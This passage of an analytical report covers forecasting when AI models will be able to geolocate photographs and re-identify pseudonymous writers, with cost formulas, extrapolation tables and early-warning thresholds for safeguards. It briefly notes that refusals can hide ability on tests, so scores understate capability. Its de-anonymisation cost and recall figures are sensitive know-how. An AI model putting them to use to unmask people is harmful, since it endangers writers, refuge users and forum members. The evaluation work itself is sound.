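**Saturated tests.** When scores are near the top of the scale, a few photographs can change the forecast a great deal. Raising a score from 96 to 98 per cent roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, but on a test of 100 photographs the difference is two pictures, and the recorded locations of some may be wrong. A forecaster should move to a harder test before scores get that high, and run several models on both tests to link the two sets of scores.

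A newer model may score higher partly because more of the test photographs have leaked into its training data. Suppose the best model's score rises from 10 to 30 per cent in a year, but half the photographs have leaked, and the newer model scores 40 per cent on those and 20 per cent on the rest. A forecast based on all the photographs would put the best model at 50 per cent in about eight months. Using only the photographs that haven't leaked, the forecast would be about 20 months, assuming leaks didn't affect the earlier score. Evaluators can correct for this by adding new photographs every year, chosen in the same way, and running the old models on them too.

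Older models may not stay available for testing for long. GIJN reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the option to select older models such as o4-mini-high. It later restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but not the models that had located photographs best in Bellingcat's tests. A forecaster should therefore collect more photographs than she needs and run each model on all of them while it is still available.

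Forecasts, like the threshold test, should use scores measured with safeguards off, because refusals can be mistaken for inability. If a model could locate 30 per cent of the photographs but declines half the requests at random, it scores 15 per cent. A later version with the same skill and no refusals would score 30 per cent, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that the ability had doubled. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a developer that trains its models to refuse more often could make a rising ability look flat. The forecaster should also record the refusal rate separately.

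A developer's impression of what a model can do can't replace a test. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers behind GeoRC, told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had dismissed worries about GPT-4 Vision, saying the model could recognise little beyond a city or a famous monument. His team found that such models were among the best tools for working out where an image was taken.

**Sudden gains from tools.** A new search tool or better instructions can suddenly raise scores without a new model. GeoTrace more than doubled GPT-5-mini's share within 1 km, while models in the invented example would take about ten months to make the same gain. A trend fitted to plain questions would miss such a jump, so the forecaster needs a second series that uses the best tools available at each date. Comparing the two series shows how much of the progress came from the models and how much from the tools.

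### Open weights and falling prices

The developer of the best closed model can use the date when it will cross a threshold to decide when to act. Forum moderators and women's refuges also need to know when an open-weight model will cross it, which requires fitting a separate curve to the best open-weight scores. The time between the two curves reaching the threshold is how long people have before safeguards on closed models stop protecting them.

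In Anthropic's photograph test, Kimi K3 scored seven percentage points below Claude Mythos Preview at 1 km. If the odds triple every year, as in the invented example, Kimi K3 is about five months behind, or about ten months if they take two years to triple. The lag can differ between abilities, so the forecaster should measure it on the test that the threshold uses. She should also allow for the possibility that a company may build a model that crosses the threshold and decide not to publish its weights.

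Forecasters need a third forecast, for price, especially when a search covers a whole forum. They can track the lowest price at which any system reaches a given recall and precision, and can usually assume that this price falls by a constant percentage each year. With the forecast price, the earlier formula for the cost of a correct name, a / R + v / P, gives a date for crossing the threshold.

Suppose a system correctly names 1 per cent of a forum's members at 90 per cent precision, each attempt costs $4, and checking a name costs $50. Each correct name then costs $456. If the price of an attempt halves every year, it will take about a year and a half to fall to $1.44, which would bring the cost of a correct name down to $200. If the system correctly named 2 per cent of members instead, the price would only have to fall to $2.89, which would take less than six months. Raising recall by one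 percentage point can therefore bring the date forward by about a year.

Cheaper models don't reduce the $50 cost of checking each name. At 90 per cent precision, checking alone costs about $56 per correct name, so the total can't fall below $56 until checking becomes cheaper too. Forecasters should therefore also watch for models that can verify a name by themselves.

### Forecasting for longer lists of people

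A re-identification system that works on 1,000 candidates may fail on a million. Researchers rarely have a million people with known identities to test on, so they have to extrapolate from shorter lists. The two-parameter formula from Rocher and colleagues does this by modelling how people fall into groups of lookalikes.

Imagine people joining a list one at a time. Each newcomer either matches an existing group, in which everyone looks the same to the attacker, or starts a new one. When the list holds n people in k groups, the chance that the next person starts a new group is

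(α + dk) / (n + α)

The parameters α and d control how often new groups appear. If d is close to 1, newcomers keep differing from everyone already on the list. If d is close to 0, most newcomers to a long list resemble someone already on it.

An attacker who tries to identify everyone, and has to guess within each group, gets on average one person right per group. The share he identifies correctly, κ, is therefore the number of groups divided by the number of people:

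κ(n) = (1 / (nd)) × [ Γ(1 + α) × Γ(n + d + α) / (Γ(d + α) × Γ(n + α)) − α ]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. Once the list is much longer than α, and provided d isn't close to 0, the share falls roughly in proportion to n^(d − 1). If the list then becomes ten times longer, the share falls to 89 per cent of its previous value when d is 0.95, and to 32 per cent when d is 0.5.

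A tester makes a forecast by measuring κ on at least two short lists, fitting α and d to the results, and calculating κ for the longer list. Rocher and colleagues checked this method on lists whose results they already knew, using only the shorter lists to predict κ for the longest. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. "Exact" means matching on fixed facts such as age and sex, "sparse" means matching on a few purchases, apps or calls, and "machine learning" covers faces, movements, contacts and writing style.

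| The full list is longer by | Exact | Sparse | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.1 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 times | 12.2 | 10.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 times | 29.0 | 32.6 | 23.4 |

The last column most closely matches what language models do. When the list grows tenfold, its errors are twice those for exact matching. The formula assumes that each person always presents the same facts to the attacker. Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that the formula has no theoretical guarantee for methods that use changing or approximate evidence, such as a person's posts.

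The formula was least accurate for writing style. The supplement by Rocher and colleagues reports a typical error of 10.8 points when the formula used results for up to 50 authors to predict results for 500. Picking a random number between zero and the last measured score would have given an error of 13.0 points. Fifty authors is a very short list, so the formula may do better with more, but it can't yet support a confident forecast about recognising a writer among a city's residents.

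Identification methods differ greatly in how quickly they lose accuracy as the number of candidates grows. Rocher and colleagues project that a face recognition system from Google would pick the right person out of 7.5 billion 62 per cent of the time. An older system for recognising authors did well on short lists but lost accuracy quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people.

Language models performed well when Lermen and colleagues used them to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. The researchers repeated the search with shorter lists of accounts and measured recall at 90 per cent precision.

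| Candidate accounts | Embeddings and reasoning | Embeddings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45% | 12% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27% | 0% |

The extrapolation for the full system is a straight line in the logarithm of the number of candidates, N:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

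Each tenfold increase in the size of the list therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. Fitting the formula from Rocher and colleagues to the results at 1,000 and 89,000 gives about 49 per cent at 1 million, close to the line's 45 per cent. At 100 million, the formula gives about 40 per cent and the line gives 27 per cent. The formula's κ describes an attacker who always answers, whereas Lermen and colleagues let their system abstain, so only the shape of the curve applies to their results.

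Both methods can be tested on a known result. From the recall at 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, each predicts recall of 58 or 59 per cent at 89,000, about three points too high. This error is smaller than the 10 points typical of machine learning methods, but it is a single case. A cautious forecast for 1 million candidates would be 35 to 55 per cent. A list of 100 million is over a thousand times longer than any that Lermen and colleagues tested, and typical errors when extrapolating that far are nearly as large as the 27 per cent figure.

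A curve that fits measured results closely can still extrapolate badly. *Expanding the attack surface* fitted a cubic curve in the logarithm of the population almost perfectly to the decline in its attack's accuracy. Rocher and colleagues tried a similar curve, a quadratic, on exact matching. Its typical error was 2.8 points when fitted to the full results, but 14.6 points when used to predict them from a list one tenth as long.

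Forecasts are more uncertain at higher precision. At 99 per cent precision with all 89,000 accounts, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 45.1 per cent in their main test and 33.0 per cent in the test of different list sizes. Choosing one figure over the other as a starting point changes the forecast more than making the list ten times longer would. In a separate test, which matched Reddit users' older comments to their newer ones, the team extrapolated from 10,000 candidates to a recall of about 35 per cent among 1 million, and warned of large margins of error.

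A longer list of candidates may also protect writers for less time than it seems. Going from 1,000 candidates to 1 million cuts the odds of a correct match from about 2.2 to 0.8. If the odds tripled every year, as in the invented example, models would make up that loss in about ten months. A developer shouldn't count on the size of the internet to protect pseudonymous writers for long.

### How wide the range should be

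Most recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

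The clearest forecasting errors were on tests. Todd joined a forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had already reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025. He also predicted a score of 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53 per cent a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to complete tasks that take people three hours, with 80 per cent reliability, by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

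Todd attributes some of his errors to treating every percentage-point gain as equal progress. He now regards a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A logistic curve also treats these two rises as nearly equal, because the odds roughly double in each.

Even so, a logistic curve would not have given a reliable forecast on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the best score at 2 per cent at the start of 2025, or 24 per cent counting OpenAI's o3 model, and 40.7 per cent at the end of the year. A logistic curve that rises from 24 to 40.7 per cent over the year reaches 94 per cent in early 2030, while one that rises from 2 to 40.7 per cent reaches it in November 2026. Models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The choice of starting score moved the forecast by more than three years, and the more recent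 score gave a much less accurate forecast.

One-year forecasts have a better record. For 2025, the median forecast in Epoch AI's comparison was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks.

These results suggest a range from a quarter of the central wait to twice that wait. Todd's FrontierMath forecast supports the early end, and the late end allows for a slope half as steep as the past trend. In the invented example, if the threshold is 40 per cent and the score of 25 per cent dates from December 2026, the trend crosses the threshold about eight months later, in August 2027. The range runs from February 2027 to March 2028.

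The early end of the range could be too early for photographs. AI companies compete on mathematics and programming and train their models heavily for them, but they have less reason to advertise skill at finding people's homes. In Bellingcat's tests, a newer model also did worse than an older one, GIJN reports. But a model's guess about a location is easy to check automatically, so a company could easily train this skill if it wanted to. Nobody has scored forecasts of how models will do on location or re-identification tests, so a forecaster should keep the wide range until someone has.

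Forecasts of models' scores also don't predict how much harm the models will cause. Todd notes that most forecasters underestimated what models could do but were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far. Attackers may likewise be slow to adopt a new ability, but a developer can't rely on that when setting a date for safeguards.

### Choosing an early-warning level

An early-warning level, like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, should sit far enough below the main threshold that safeguards will be ready before a model crosses. If the odds grow by a factor g each year, and the developer needs L years of notice, then

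warning odds = threshold odds / g^L

The notice has to cover the time to build and check the safeguards, plus the longest gap between tests, because a model could pass the warning level the day after a test. Suppose the safeguards take six months and the developer tests every three months, so the notice, L, is 0.75 years. A threshold of 40 per cent has odds of 0.667. If the odds triple every year, the warning odds are 0.667 / 3^0.75, or 0.29, which is a score of 23 per cent. The best model in the invented example already scores 25 per cent, so the developer should start building the safeguards now.

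That calculation assumes progress stays on trend. If progress speeds up, the warning level has to be lower to give the same notice, and the table shows how much lower. The early end of the range corresponds to four times the trend's slope.

| Notice needed | Trend continues | Twice the slope | Four times the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 months | 28% | 18% | 7% |
| 9 months | 23% | 11% | 2% |
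| 12 months | 18% | 7% | 1% |

A warning level of 2 per cent would be useless, since every model in Anthropic's photograph test scored well above it. No sensible warning level, therefore, gives reliable notice of the fastest plausible progress to a developer that needs nine months. The developer does better to shorten that time by building the safeguards in advance. If only three months of final checks and testing gaps remain, a warning at 18 per cent is early enough even at four times the slope.

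A low warning level gives a warning long before models cross the threshold if progress is slow. For example, if the developer sets the level at 11 per cent and progress is then half as fast as the trend, the warning comes three years before the crossing. That is acceptable if the warning triggers only preparation, such as building a detector for bulk requests, which is useful in the meantime. It would be hard to justify withholding a model's weights for three years on the same evidence.

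Scores also rise in jumps. If a developer releases one major model a year and the odds triple with each release, a model at 20 per cent is followed by one at 43 per cent. A warning level of 23 per cent would then give no notice, because the first model to pass it would also be past the threshold. The developer can avoid this by testing unfinished versions during training and counting the months until the planned release.
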